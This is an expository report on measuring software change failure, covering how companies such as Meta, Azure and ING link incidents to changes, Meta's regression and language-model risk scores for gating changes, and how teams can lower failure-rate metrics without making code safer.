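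Live problems are harder, because engineers may have no test that reproduces them. Meta's *Leveraging AI for efficient incident response* (2024) describes a system that used clues such as code ownership to narrow thousands of recent changes to a few hundred, then had a language model choose five. When the system was tested on past investigations with only the information engineers had at the start, the five included the true cause 42% of the time. The model was small by today's standards, so 42% is unlikely to be the limit. Meta's *DrP* (2025) describes a later platform that runs 50,000 automated analyses a day for over 300 teams and has cut the time to resolve incidents by 20–80%. That reduction shows the analyses are useful, but it doesn't measure how often they find the right change.

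Gandalf, the Azure system that Li and colleagues built, checks whether faults appear when a new version is deployed and on the machines that receive it. Several rollouts could often explain the same fault, since about 45% of Azure's clusters receive more than one deployment a day. Over eight months, 92.4% of the rollouts that Gandalf flagged among software running on customers' host machines were bad, and it missed none that caused a high-impact outage.

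### How long faults take to appear

Every method depends on how long people wait. Published delays range from minutes to months, partly because they measure different intervals:

| Where | Interval | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | From merging a change to detecting a newly broken test | Median 107 minutes, cut to 37 by running the likeliest failures first |
| Azure | From rollout to fault | Within an hour for most catastrophic faults; over 32 hours in one example of a slow fault |
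| IBM | From change to incident, 100 cases | Within an hour in 3%; on the same day in 11% |
| ING | From change to incident, 153 pairs | Within an hour in all |
| Microsoft 365 | From the July fix to the November outage | About four months |

Kondareddy and colleagues write that, after detection, finding the culprit change and rolling it back can take another half hour to several hours, so a Google developer may wait four hours or longer to learn of a broken test.

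The IBM and ING figures are very far apart. Kapel and colleagues take the ING figure as a sign that harmful changes there tend to cause incidents quickly. Engineers may instead be recording mostly the links that are easy to see. Someone will probably connect a fault to a change made ten minutes earlier, but a fault that appears three weeks after a change may never be linked to it, which would make the average delay look shorter than it is.

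If IBM's pattern is typical, a company that watches each change for only a day will miss most of the harm. Gandalf combines a fast check, covering the hour before and after a deployment, with a slower one covering 30 days. Microsoft Azure's *Advancing safe deployment with AIOps* notes that some faults don't show for several days. Kapel and colleagues counted a change as harmless only if, among other conditions, no incident followed within 14 days, while the IBM study used 30 days. ING's 14 days came from an internal rule about closing tickets on time, not from how long faults take to appear. The July fix would have passed as harmless under either limit.

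Gradual releases limit the damage from faults that engineers catch early, but they can make the remaining faults harder to detect later. Surfing Complexity's *The hidden trade-offs of fine-grained progressive rollouts* (2025) points out that engineers usually look for the moment when a graph jumped. If a fault raises the error rate from 1% to 3% and the new version reaches everyone at once, the graph jumps by two percentage points. If the version reaches another 2% of users every hour, the error rate rises in 50 steps of 0.04 points, and no single moment stands out.

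### How many reverts mark a harmful change?

Suppose a company makes 10,000 changes, of which 2% are harmful. Its developers revert 60% of the harmful changes. They also revert 1% of the harmless ones, because they wrongly blame them for a problem or are too cautious.

- Harmful changes reverted: 200 × 0.60 = 120
- Harmless changes reverted: 9,800 × 0.01 = 98
- Share of reverts that mark a harmful change: 120 ÷ 218 = 55%

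Developers revert only 1% of harmless changes by mistake, but harmless changes outnumber harmful ones by 49 to 1, so these mistakes make up almost half of all reverts. A revert is still informative, because it raises the probability that a change is harmful from 2% to 55%. The lack of a revert is less informative, because it only lowers that probability to 0.8% (80 of the 9,782 changes that nobody reverted).

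The result is much more sensitive to some of these assumptions than to others:

| Changes that are harmful | Harmful changes reverted | Harmless changes reverted | Reverts that mark a harmful change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 60% | 1% | 55% |
| 2% | 90% | 1% | 65% |
| 2% | 60% | 3% | 29% |
| 2% | 60% | 0.1% | 92% |
| 0.2% | 60% | 1% | 11% |
| 10% | 60% | 1% | 87% |

Catching 90% of the harmful changes instead of 60% helps modestly, but reverting fewer harmless changes helps far more. This is a good reason for Google to wait for strong evidence before it reverts a change automatically.

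An incident link can greatly strengthen the evidence that a reverted change was harmful. If reviewers link 30% of harmful changes to an incident but only 0.1% of harmless ones, and if reverts and incident links are independent, a change with both is over 99% likely to be harmful. However, the two are rarely independent. For example, an engineer who suspects the wrong change may revert it and then name it in the incident report.

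### Comparing base rates

The table's last two rows differ only in the base rate, the share of all changes that are harmful. Companies' published figures for similar rates vary enormously. *Learning from Change* (Kapel, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026) gives a second figure for ING, from a later and longer period.

| Source | What counts as a failure | Out of | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One organization within Meta, 2022–23 | A SEV that reviewers traced to a change | Changes | 0.17–0.23% |
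| ING, July–December 2022 | A link to an incident in the top two of five priority levels | Closed change tickets | 1% |
| ING, November 2022–October 2023 | The same | Closed change tickets | 2.4% |
| Prime Video | An incident with a Correction of Error report | Commits to production | About 5% |
| Median DORA respondent, 2025 | Degraded service that needed repair | Changes or releases, as respondents judged | 8–16% |

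Prime Video and Meta set different thresholds for a formal report, so the 25-fold difference between them doesn't mean that Prime Video's engineers are 25 times as careless. A minor fault that leads to a report at Prime Video might not count as a SEV at Meta. DORA's threshold is lower still, because its question also covers faults that never lead to a report.

The denominator matters just as much. If 0.2% of changes cause a severe incident and a company ships 50 changes in each deployment, about 9.5% of its deployments will contain at least one such change (1 − 0.998⁵⁰). That puts the company inside DORA's median band, although the changes themselves are no less safe. In Apache DevLake's benchmark bands, a rate of up to 5% is "elite". Meta's organization and ING would both qualify, but only because their figures are per change and the bands are for deployments.

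The kinds of work differ too. ING's tickets cover hardware and networks as well as software, and Meta's figure comes from just one of the company's many organizations.

Even ING's two figures are hard to compare with each other. The share more than doubled between periods that overlap by two months. The rise may have occurred because ING's systems became less reliable, or because its engineers became more diligent about recording which change caused an incident.

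## Scoring the risk of a change before release

In one organization at Meta, reviewers traced SEVs to about two in every thousand changes, but only after the SEVs had occurred. Meta also uses these findings to train Diff Risk Score, a model that estimates, before a new change goes live, how likely it is to cause a SEV. This estimate is called a commit risk score, and holding back changes that score above a set level is called gating.

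For more than 20 years, researchers have built models that score the risk of a change, usually under the name "just-in-time defect prediction". Meta's model is unusual because it uses expert labels and because the company has published the results of acting on its scores.

### From frozen folders to scored changes

Diff Risk Score grew out of code freezes at Meta. Around Black Friday, traffic is heavy and few engineers are on duty, so Meta used to block nearly all changes. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company loosened this rule. Engineers objected that the freeze also blocked changes to internal tools, which could not hurt users. Meta then asked an expert in each area to list the parts of the code where changes were most dangerous.

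The researchers checked these lists against past records and found that the lists would have held back 27.3% of all changes and 38% of the changes that caused SEVs, a share called the capture rate. Holding back a random 27.3% of changes would have caught about 27.3% of the harmful ones, so the lists did only modestly better than random selection.

Statistical models did much better at the same level of gating. One model scored each file and gave a change the score of its riskiest file, for a capture rate of 56%. Another scored the change as a whole and reached 60.8%. In both, the most informative feature was whether an earlier SEV-causing change had touched the same files. The models therefore relied heavily on where a change was in the code rather than what it did.

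The production version that Abreu and colleagues describe is a logistic regression with about a dozen features, which engineers picked from almost 100 candidates. They include:

- how many lines the change adds and deletes, relative to the size of the file
- how many files it touches, and how many people have edited them
- whether the file or its folder has been involved in a SEV
- whether the code belongs to a critical service
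- how complex the code is, and in which language
- how many changes the author has made before, and whether the author created the file

In a logistic regression, each feature multiplies the odds of the outcome by a fixed amount. Suppose that a routine change has odds of 1 to 1,000 of causing a SEV, that an earlier SEV in the file multiplies the odds by 4, and that a critical service multiplies them by 2.5. A change with both features has odds of 10 to 1,000, or a probability of about 1%.

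Some of the multipliers can look absurd. Mockus and colleagues found that changes with more reviewers and better-tested code had a higher risk of causing a SEV. Experienced engineers can sense which changes are dangerous and give them extra scrutiny, but some still fail. The model doesn't measure that intuition, so it associates the scrutiny with the failures, though the scrutiny presumably doesn't cause them. The association doesn't harm the model's predictions, but a developer who treated the model as advice would ask for fewer reviewers. Meta could not deploy such a model, so it chose other features that predicted about as well and suggested more sensible remedies.

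### Reading a score from a language model

The regression takes no account of what the code does. It can flag a change that only adds comments because a SEV once involved the same file, and it can miss a coding pattern that repeatedly causes SEVs.

Abreu and colleagues therefore turned to language models. They built their best one from a version of CodeLlama, Meta's published model for writing code, with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained it further on the company's code and past changes, then fine-tuned it, which means giving it extra training on a specific task. Each fine-tuning example contained a change's title, its test plan (the commands its author ran to check it) and the edited code, followed by a label of 1 if the change had caused a SEV and 0 if not. The model learned to produce this label as its next token. Tokens are the units of text that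 a language model generates one at a time.

To score a new change, the system leaves off the label and takes the model's probabilities for "0" and "1" as the next token. Suppose they are 0.70 and 0.29, with 0.01 left for all other tokens. A simple score is 0.29 ÷ (0.29 + 0.70), or about 0.29. Unlike a plain answer of 0 or 1, such scores can be used to rank thousands of changes. The researchers decided against asking a model to write out a risk score because it might not apply the same scale to every change.

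A score of 0.29 does not mean a 29% chance of a SEV. SEVs are so rare that a model could do well in training by always answering 0, so the researchers resampled the training data to contain one harmful change for every five harmless ones. The ratio in the test data was about 1 to 590, so a score of 0.5 would correspond to a real probability of only about 0.8%, even if the scores were perfectly accurate for the resampled data. Meta avoids this problem by acting on a change's rank. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes thresholds as percentiles, so a team can, for example, set a rule for the safest 5% of changes.

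### One flagged change in 140

The researchers tested the models on 181,052 changes from July to early October 2023, all later than the training data. Of these, 305 had caused SEVs. Meta gated 5% of changes at weekends, 10% in periods of medium impact on users and 50% in periods of high impact. The counts below follow from the published percentages:

| Share held back | Changes held back | Incidents caught by the regression | Incidents caught by the best language model | Harmful share of the language model's held-back changes |
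| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 9,053 | 57 (18.7%) | 80 (26.2%) | 0.9% |
| 10% | 18,105 | 85 (27.9%) | 129 (42.3%) | 0.7% |
| 50% | 90,526 | 258 (84.6%) | 270 (88.5%) | 0.3% |

The last column shows precision, the share of held-back changes that would have caused an incident. It matters most to developers whose changes the gate has blocked. At 10% gating, that share is about one in 140 (129 of some 18,100 changes).

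The low precision is only partly due to the model, because harmful changes are rare. The test set contains just 305 of them, so even a model that caught them all would have a precision of 1.7% if it had to hold back 18,105 changes. A change that the gate holds back is still about four times as likely to cause an incident as the average change, and more than six times as likely as one that it lets through.

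Gating more changes soon stops being worthwhile. Raising the gated share from 10% to 50% catches another 141 incidents but holds back another 72,400 changes. Only 0.19% of those extra changes are harmful, barely above the 0.17% rate for all changes. Gating half of all changes therefore makes sense only when an outage would be unusually costly.

Whether one in 140 is good enough depends on what the company does with a flagged change. If a second engineer spends 20 minutes on each, review takes about 47 hours per harmful change, and the engineer still has to spot the fault. If the company holds each flagged change for a week, it delays 140 changes to postpone or prevent one incident. "Caught" in the table means only that the gate would have held the change back.

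The capture rates are approximate because there were only 305 incidents, and chance could move the 42.3% by five or six percentage points. The language model's lead over the regression at 10% gating is too large to be due to chance, but the 12 extra incidents it caught at 50% gating could be. In a second organization at Meta, whose changes it had not trained on, the language model caught 39.4% of 160 incidents at 10% gating, while that organization's own regression caught 26.3%.

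Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning. When the researchers left the same language model unchanged and trained a separate classifier on its internal representation of each change, the capture rate at 10% gating was only 22.6%, below the regression's. Training on past changes also helped. The 13-billion-parameter model, which had this training, beat a fine-tuned 34-billion-parameter model trained on Meta's code but not on its history of changes (42.3% against 35.7%).

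These models are old, and newer ones may do better. Adams and colleagues mention flagging 10% of changes and catching 60% of the harmful ones as an example of what the score is meant to achieve, not as a test result. On the 2023 data, that capture rate would raise precision to only about 1%.

### Prime Video and the banks

The streaming service Prime Video has a similar reason to want a score, because it blocks all deployments during big live sports events. Kurup and colleagues built a model for it from the 149 risky commits they had traced through 377 incident reports, plus 2,831 commits with no known incident. They used 28 features of the change itself and left out the author's record and the file's history, partly for privacy and partly so that the model would work on new projects. They used Claude Sonnet 3.7, a language model from Anthropic, to measure properties such as how deeply the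 code was nested, and made the prediction with a standard method that combines many small decision trees.

The study's main results are an average recall of 0.83 and an average F1 score of 0.81 across two datasets, one from Prime Video and the other a public collection of changes to open-source projects. Recall is the same quantity as Meta's capture rate, and F1 is an average of precision and recall that is high only if both are. For Prime Video alone, recall was 0.788, precision 0.926 and F1 0.846.

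Prime Video's precision of 92.6% is about 130 times the 0.7% that Meta's model achieved at 10% gating. Part of the gap comes from the base rate, because 5% of Prime Video's commits were risky, a higher share than at Meta. But the results imply only about nine false alarms among Prime Video's 2,831 safe commits. A model with that false-alarm rate and the same recall would still have a precision of almost 30% at Meta's base rate.

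This result may be inflated because Kurup and colleagues split their data at random, not by date, so the model could learn from commits made after the ones it had to score. The 149 risky commits also came from about 100 code reviews, so some presumably belonged to the same piece of work. If such related commits were split between the training and test data, the model could do well by recognizing near-copies. Logistic regression, which is worse at this kind of matching, had an F1 score of only 0.145, which may be a sign of this problem. Prime Video had not yet deployed the model, and the researchers planned to run it silently during live events first.

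Measures of size were surprisingly weak predictors. F1 fell to 0.565 with only features such as lines added and files changed, while features of the code's structure alone gave 0.809. Leaving out the size features made no real difference. Kurup and colleagues conclude that complexity matters more than volume. At Meta, however, Mockus and colleagues found that the number of lines changed was among the strongest predictors in their regression. Some of the disagreement may come from how Kurup and colleagues handled commits that touched several files. They averaged the measurements across files, so ten lines in each of 20 files would look much like ten lines in one.

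They also asked two versions of Claude directly whether each commit was risky, and F1 never rose above 0.27. Sonnet 4.5 did better than Sonnet 3.7, but both are well behind the models available in late 2026.

ING scores changes at the planning stage. Kapel and colleagues trained models on its 175,000 change tickets, using details such as the description of the change and the team responsible. Their best model outperformed the bank's existing rules, and adding the team's record of past changes and incidents helped modestly. They ruled out large language models because a bank must be able to show regulators how it approved a change. Engineers are meant to use the scores to decide which changes deserve a closer look, and a person still makes every approval decision.

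In *Code Revert Prediction with Graph Neural Networks*, Pei, Alamir and colleagues (2024) tried to predict reverts instead of incidents at the bank J.P. Morgan Chase. Developers had reverted fewer than 4% of the roughly 30,000 commits in the data, which covered one month. Given one reverted commit and one other, the best model would rank the reverted one as riskier about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The strongest single predictor was how often developers had reverted the code in the previous 30 days, much as past SEVs were at Meta.

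Smaller teams can try risk scoring with *DRS-OSS* (2025), an open-source tool that runs on a single graphics card with 20 GB of memory. The Google and Microsoft systems described earlier do a related job at a later stage. Google's selects which changes to undo after tests break, and Microsoft's Gandalf checks for faults as a new version rolls out.

### The winter freeze of 2023

Meta ran its first large trial of gating changes by risk score over three days in July 2023, using the model that scored files. The gate stopped 26% of changes, and about a third of those went ahead after the developer gave an acceptable reason. Traffic reached a record high, and no major SEV followed.

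The model that scored whole changes took over for the winter holidays, from mid-November into January. It gated only 16% of changes, and 5.7% of all changes were gated but went ahead with a stated reason. Mockus and colleagues report that developers landed (merged) 42% more changes than during the previous winter's freeze, while SEVs fell by 52% and the cost of dealing with them fell by 47%. SEVs per landed change therefore fell by about 66% (1 − 0.48 ÷ 1.42).

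This result is impressive, but comparing two winters cannot show how much of it was due to the score. Meta's products, staff and testing tools could all have changed in a year, and the previous winter could have been unusually bad. The paper also gives no counts for the two winters, and a fall from 21 SEVs to 10 would be much weaker evidence than a fall from 210 to 101.

The fall is also larger than the researchers' historical analysis would predict. In that analysis, the experts' lists let through 62% of harmful changes, while the new model let through 39% when gating 27.3% of all changes. If the previous winter's freeze relied on the experts' lists and the number of proposed changes stayed the same, switching to the model would reduce SEVs by about 37%. The actual gate was looser, so the expected reduction would be smaller. Something else probably helped. Developers may have taken more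 care because they knew about the gate, which would be a real benefit of gating, or the cause may have been unrelated to the gate.

Some of the missing SEVs may also have occurred later. Developers can wait for a freeze to end and then land the same change, and Mockus and colleagues say the main purpose of weekend freezes is to delay SEVs until weekdays. Counting SEVs only until the freeze ends would make postponed SEVs look as if they had been prevented.

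Successful gating also biases the data used to retrain the model. If a reviewer finds and fixes the fault in a held-back change, the change enters the records as harmless. A model retrained on those records will underestimate the risk of similar changes.

Meta says that during a major partner event in 2024, developers landed more than 10,000 changes that a code freeze would once have blocked, "with minimal production impact". By 2025, the company had expanded its risk tools to 19 uses, including choosing which tests to run and which reviewers to ask, and was developing similar models for configuration changes. It now also uses low risk scores to help decide which AI-written changes can skip human review.

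### What the developer sees

A blocked developer will want to know what is wrong with the change. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) shows an example of the warning in Meta's review tool. It advises the developer to split the work into smaller changes, get approval from two reviewers, and write a fuller test plan than the current one, which is two characters long. It also lists reasons for the score, including that files in the change have caused SEVs before. Another reason, "The DRS LLM predicts high risk based on diff content", doesn't tell the developer what in the change is risky.

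Liu and colleagues tried to improve on this by highlighting suspicious code. They used attention weights, numbers inside a language model that determine how much it draws on each part of the input when it produces a token. They added up these weights for each hunk, a block of neighboring edited lines, and highlighted the two hunks with the highest totals. To test the method, they asked engineers to mark the lines responsible for past outages. The change's author usually chose the lines, and three other engineers checked them.

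The top two hunks included at least one faulty line in 53.85% of changes, and a developer had to read about 26% of the edited lines to check those hunks. Highlighting a quarter of the lines at random would often hit a faulty one too, so the method is perhaps twice as good as chance. Almost all the coverage rates in the paper are multiples of 1/26, which suggests that the test included only about 26 changes and the method succeeded on 14. With so few changes, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 35% to 71%.

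Of 55 pieces of feedback from developers who tried the highlighting, 48 were negative, although people with complaints are more likely to respond. Some pointed out that the tool highlighted test files, automatically generated code or boilerplate. A deeper problem is that attention doesn't show whether a line raised or lowered the risk score, so a highlighted line may be one of the safer parts of the change.

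### Did the risk fall, or only the score?

The best evidence about acting on the scores comes from a randomized trial, which avoids the problems of comparing one winter with another. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 15,794 changes with scores in the riskiest 5% to two groups over five weeks. The 7,981 changes in the control group went through the usual review. For the other 7,813, the system added a recommended reviewer. It also showed a warning if the change's author tried to land it without dealing with the risk, though the author could give a reason and proceed.

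In the group with the extra reviewer, 9.56% more changes ended with a score below the high-risk threshold, and authors abandoned 13% more changes. Reviewers wrote 6% more comments and authors produced 5% more revisions, while the time from publishing a change to landing it rose by only 0.45%. These are relative increases, so if 20% of the control group's changes had ended below the threshold, about 21.9% of the other group's would have.

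The system assigned the groups at random, so the extra reviewer and the warning almost certainly caused these differences. But the researchers did not list incidents among the outcomes, and they acknowledge that the final score is a model's output and not an observed risk.

The score can fall without any change to the code because the language model's input includes the test plan. The review tool prompts authors to expand short test plans, and an author who describes the same tests more fully may get a lower score for equally risky code. On the other hand, one would expect more discussion and more revisions if reviewers were finding real faults. An abandoned change cannot cause an incident, although its author may submit the same idea in a new change.

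A second trial gives a little more reason for doubt. For two weeks, the researchers compared two ways of choosing the extra reviewer for 5,372 changes. With the new method, the recommended reviewers wrote about 10% more comments and approved about 8% more changes, but the two methods did not measurably differ in how many changes ended below the threshold. Either the more active reviewers did not make the code safer, or the score did not reflect the improvement. The trial was also only a third the size of the first and may have been too small to detect a modest effect.

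Counting incidents (SEVs) in the first trial might not have shown whether the extra reviewer prevented them. If 0.9% of changes in the riskiest 5% cause a SEV, as in the 2023 test, each group would have had about 70 SEVs, enough to reliably detect only a reduction of about 40% or more. Meta would need roughly 340,000 high-risk changes to detect a 10% reduction, which would take about two years at the trial's pace.

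## How teams can lower the number without making changes safer

A team's change failure rate can fall because its changes have become safer or because the team counts or ships them differently. Meta's extra-reviewer trial left a similar doubt about risk scores. A failure rate is easier to influence than a risk score because the people who produce the rate often decide what it includes.

The June team from the earlier example had 20 failures in 200 deployments, a rate of 10%. The failures were ten rollbacks, six hotfixes and four new features switched off with a flag. Suppose the team's manager sets a target of 8% for July, when the team plans similar work and would make as many mistakes. The team has at least seven ways to hit the target without writing better code.

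### Seven ways to hit the target

The crudest method is to pad the number of deployments. A team with 20 failures in 200 deployments has a failure rate of 10%. If it also corrects 200 typos in code comments and deploys each correction separately, it will have 20 failures in 400 deployments, or 5%. The extra deployments waste engineers' time, and customers have as many problems as before.

The team could also relabel five of the failures as "known issues", meaning faults it knew about and chose to live with. It would then have 15 failures in 200 deployments, or 7.5%. The label is sometimes accurate, as when a team knowingly releases a page that looks slightly wrong in an old browser. Relabelling hides harm without adding to it, at least at first, but teams rarely investigate known issues thoroughly, so the same fault may come back.

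Hotfixes are easy to spot in the records because they are unplanned. If the team puts those six repairs into its next planned releases instead, it records six fewer failures and six fewer deployments, which makes the rate 14 ÷ 194, or 7.2%. All six failures would still count under DORA's survey question, but arguably not under its narrower definition. The longer a repair waits, the more harm the fault can do. The online shop's split-payment fault cost about 50 customers an hour their gift-card money, so waiting for the next release would affect at most another 50 customers if the shop deploys every hour, but could affect 8,400 if it deploys once a week. Facebook repaired most critical faults in the next planned release once it was releasing every few hours.

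Switching off a feature flag instead of rolling back is harder to judge, because it can lower the number but is often the right thing to do. June's total includes four flag switches only because someone recorded them. A dashboard based only on the deployment log would show 16 failures, or 8%. If the team also used flags for eight of the ten faults it would have rolled back, the dashboard would show two rollbacks and six hotfixes, or 4%. A flag can stop the damage sooner than a rollback, so customers may well be better off, but the team would have made as many faulty changes as before.

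Splitting risky changes into smaller deployments can also lower the failure rate both by preventing failures and by simply adding deployments. Suppose 40 of June's deployments contained changes that the team knew were risky, and these produced all 20 failures. In July the team splits each risky change into five deployments, which makes 200, and the other 160 bring the total to 360. If one piece of each faulty change still fails, there are still 20 failures, but the rate is 20 ÷ 360, or 5.6%. Harvey recommends making every change as small as possible, and splitting could reduce both the number of failures and the damage from each if the team can check and undo each piece separately. If the first four deployments only add code that nothing uses yet and the fifth connects it all, most of the risk remains in the fifth.

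The team can also leave a faulty version live to avoid recording a rollback. If it does this in four of the ten cases, it records 16 failures, or 8%, but the delay directly harms customers. A rollback within half an hour would limit the gift-card fault to about 25 customers, while leaving it live from Friday evening to Monday morning would affect about 3,000. Occasionally the team has to wait because it cannot roll back safely.

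Avoiding risky work is the hardest of these tactics to detect. Suppose 20 of June's deployments replaced an outdated payments library, and eight of them ended in a rollback. If the team avoids such projects in July, it will have 12 failures in 180 deployments, or 6.7%. Customers will have fewer problems that month, but DORA lists fixing security vulnerabilities among the reasons to change software, and a vulnerability in the old library remains until somebody replaces it. It is sensible to postpone such work until after a busy season, as Meta does with its code freezes, but not to keep postponing it every month.

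### Do teams actually do this?

Many practitioners think teams lower their change failure rate without making changes safer. According to TechBeacon, companies increasingly write "improve DORA metrics" into their formal objectives. In DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), the podcast host Viktor Farcic claims that every technical metric is gamed. Beck, in *Developer Productivity Metrics*, adds that besides spoiling the data, "people degrade the system to produce the number". These are the impressions of experienced people, who give no counts or named cases.

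Nobody seems to have published a field study of how often software teams manipulate their change failure rate. The clearest documented case of padding in software involves pull requests from volunteers. In 2020, Hacktoberfest, an annual event that encourages open-source contributions, offered a free T-shirt to anyone who submitted four pull requests. According to Signadot's *The Wrong Way to Use DORA Metrics*, videos spread word of an easy way to get the shirt, and maintainers received thousands of frivolous pull requests. This shows how quickly people will pad a count for a small reward. But the participants were mostly strangers to the projects and, unlike employees, did not have to live with the code afterwards.

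There is better evidence that teams have the opportunity. In the companies that Increment's *What happens when the pager goes off?* surveyed, the on-call engineer who answers an alert also decides how severe the problem is. In most cases that engineer belongs to the group of developers who wrote the code. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Incident Review and Postmortem Best Practices* found a similar routine at most of the companies that responded to its survey, where an engineer confirms an outage and then declares an incident. (Its author warns that teams that take incidents seriously were probably likelier to respond.)

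Companies also attach targets to these labels. GitLab's *Incident Metrics*, a page in the software company's public handbook, sets a goal of bringing more than 80% of incidents at severity levels S1 and S2 under control within 30 minutes. Suppose a company with such a goal has ten such incidents and controls seven in time, or 70%. If its engineers downgrade two of the slow ones to S3, the figure rises to seven out of eight, or 87.5%. There is no sign that GitLab's engineers do this.

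Missing reports are weak evidence of gaming, because people have many other reasons not to file them. A National Academies review of incident reporting in other industries found very little research on why individuals do or don't report. It grouped the reasons into fear of punishment or embarrassment, a belief that management would ignore the report, acceptance of incidents as part of the job, and the time and trouble of filing. Of these, only fear has much to do with protecting a metric. On-call engineers may also dismiss a real fault because they are tired from handling so many false alarms. Carrier Management (2026) reported on a vendor's survey in which 77% of on-call teams received at least ten alerts a day, and 57% said that fewer than 30% of their alerts called for action.

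Incident counts can also be too high. Deuschl (2025) uses the term "un-incidents" for events that people declare as incidents because they are afraid of missing something or see no other way to get help. A company whose incident numbers look suspicious therefore can't assume that they are too low.

### Honest records are noisy too

Even a team that records everything accurately can misread its figures, because serious failures are rare and vary greatly in length. The problem is worst for mean time to resolve (MTTR), the average length of an incident. A vendor's executive told Carrier Management that no measure of incident response is more widely tracked than MTTR.

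Suppose 19 incidents last 30 minutes each and one lasts 24 hours. The average is about 100 minutes, but without the long incident it would be 30. Surfing Complexity's *MTTR* (2024) suggests checking whether a few long incidents account for most of a company's downtime. If they do, the durations probably follow a power law, in which extreme values are common enough to dominate the average. One year's average may then be far from the long-run average.

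In *Incident Metrics in SRE* (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping live services running), Štěpán Davidovič of Google took real incident records from three companies and simulated a product that made every incident 10% shorter. Average resolution time still got worse in 38% of the simulations for one company, 40% for another and 20% for the third, as quoted in *Measuring Changes in Breach Rates* (Benninghoff, 2024). The samples were not tiny, since the three companies had 173, 103 and 609 incidents in 2019, according to the slides for *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics* (Nash, 2022).

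Nash found similarly lopsided durations in the VOID (Verica Open Incident Database), a public collection that then held 1,856 incident reports from 610 organizations. Verica, the company that created it, also found no correlation between an incident's duration and its severity. The VOID is not a random sample, because companies choose which incidents to report publicly. Still, the finding fits the gift-card example, where a fault that takes people's money for an hour could do more damage than a help page that loads slowly for a week.

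Counting incidents instead of timing them avoids the problem of extreme durations, but small counts are also noisy. Benninghoff simulated a large firm that suffers a data breach roughly once every three years and then adopts a safeguard that cuts the risk by 25%. The firm had fewer breaches in the five years after the change than in the five years before it in only 48% of the simulations, and more breaches in 29%. It took 250 years of data on each side of the change for breaches to fall in 96% of the simulations.

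The June team has far more failures to count, so its monthly rate is more reliable. If each deployment's chance of failing dropped from 10% to 7.5%, the team would see fewer failures the next month nearly 80% of the time and more about one time in six. If the chance stayed at 10%, the team would still report 7.5% or less about one month in seven. A manager who reacts to each month's figure will therefore sometimes reward luck and sometimes punish real improvement. Relabelling failures lowers the figure more dependably than luck or real improvement does, because the team can wait until the month is over and reclassify exactly as many as it needs to.

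Davidovič concludes that averages such as MTTR are "poorly suited for decision making or trend analysis". In *Incident Management Metrics That Matter*, two Datadog engineers, de Vesine and Luck, make the same criticism of raw incident counts and say that both create perverse incentives. By contrast, O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale* describes how Microsoft Azure, which operates on a scale that very few companies share, used such metrics to decide where to invest in reliability. Azure agreed on goals with the owners of each service and, for noisy data, used percentiles, which a single extreme outage distorts less than it does an average.

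### What economic theory predicts

If direct evidence of gaming is thin, the theoretical reasons to expect it are much stronger. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model a worker who divides effort among several tasks and earns a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured results. With one measure, the job is worth this much to the worker:

wage + b × expected result − cost of effort − ½ × r × b² × σ²

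Here b is the bonus for each unit of the measured result, r is how strongly the worker dislikes risk, and σ² is the variance of the noise in the measure. The last term is the extra amount the employer has to pay to compensate the worker for an uncertain bonus. It grows with the noise, because a noisier measure makes the bonus depend more on luck. This alone is a reason not to attach large bonuses to monthly failure rates.

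Holmstrom and Milgrom's more important result is that a fixed wage can be best even when the employer has a good measure of one task, if other tasks can't be measured. In the main version of their model, the burden on the worker depends only on total effort, not on how the worker divides it. Suppose a developer has 40 hours a week to split between keeping recorded failures low, which earns a bonus, and replacing the outdated payments library, which earns nothing extra. Each hour moved from the library to keeping failures low raises the expected bonus without adding to the total effort, so in the model the developer moves all of them. With a fixed wage, the developer has no financial reason to prefer either task and may as well divide the time as the employer wishes. The harder it is to measure the other tasks, the weaker the case for rewarding the measurable one.

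This fits the June team's decision to avoid risky but needed work. Real developers also care about their software and their colleagues, so they probably would not neglect the library as completely as the model predicts. The model is also about pay, while many teams have only a dashboard and a manager who looks at it. Reputation and promotion can work like a bonus, but the strength of their effect has to be measured and cannot be derived from the theory.

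Holmstrom and Milgrom's favorite example is teaching. Critics of bonuses based on test scores feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to teach the basic skills on the test. In a footnote, they mention a worse case, a South Carolina teacher who gave students the answers to a statewide test in 1989 to get a better performance rating. This is closer to relabelling failures than to neglecting a task, because it changed the scores without changing what the students knew.

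### Four versions of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is hard to use here because it covers both kinds of behavior. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways a measure can stop tracking a goal when people are under pressure to improve the measure. Each fits one of the June team's options.

Regressional Goodhart is the simplest form of Goodhart's law. If a measure equals the goal plus noise, choosing the best scores also means choosing favorable noise. Suppose a company has 50 teams, each making 200 deployments with a true failure rate of 10%. The luckiest team will typically report 5% or 6%, and the company may reward it for that luck. Differences in labeling have the same effect. If some teams routinely file small faults under "known issues" and others don't, a ranking by failure rate will favor the lenient teams even if nobody intended to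 cheat.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when pressure to improve a measure pushes it into a range where it no longer tracks the goal in the usual way. Splitting changes is a plausible case. Going from a hundred changes per deployment to five may well make a service safer. But if a team then cuts a single change into fragments that make no sense on their own, the changes become little clearer, and each half-finished state has to work alongside the old code. The advice to work in small pieces came from experience with ordinary teams and may not hold for fragments that small.

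In causal Goodhart, whoever is in charge intervenes in a way that breaks the link between measure and goal. Normally, a fault harms users, engineers roll back the change, and the dashboard counts the rollback as a failure. Suppose a manager reduces the number of rollbacks by requiring a director's signature for each one. The recorded failure rate will fall, but faulty versions will stay live longer while engineers get the signature.

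Adversarial Goodhart involves people with their own goals. Its best-known form is the cobra effect, named after a possibly untrue story about colonial India, where a reward for dead cobras led people to breed them. Similarly, if a company rewards a lower failure rate, a team can lower it in a way the company had not considered, such as by deploying 200 typo corrections. Hacktoberfest is an even closer match to the cobra effect, because its organizers wanted to help open-source maintainers and instead gave them more work.

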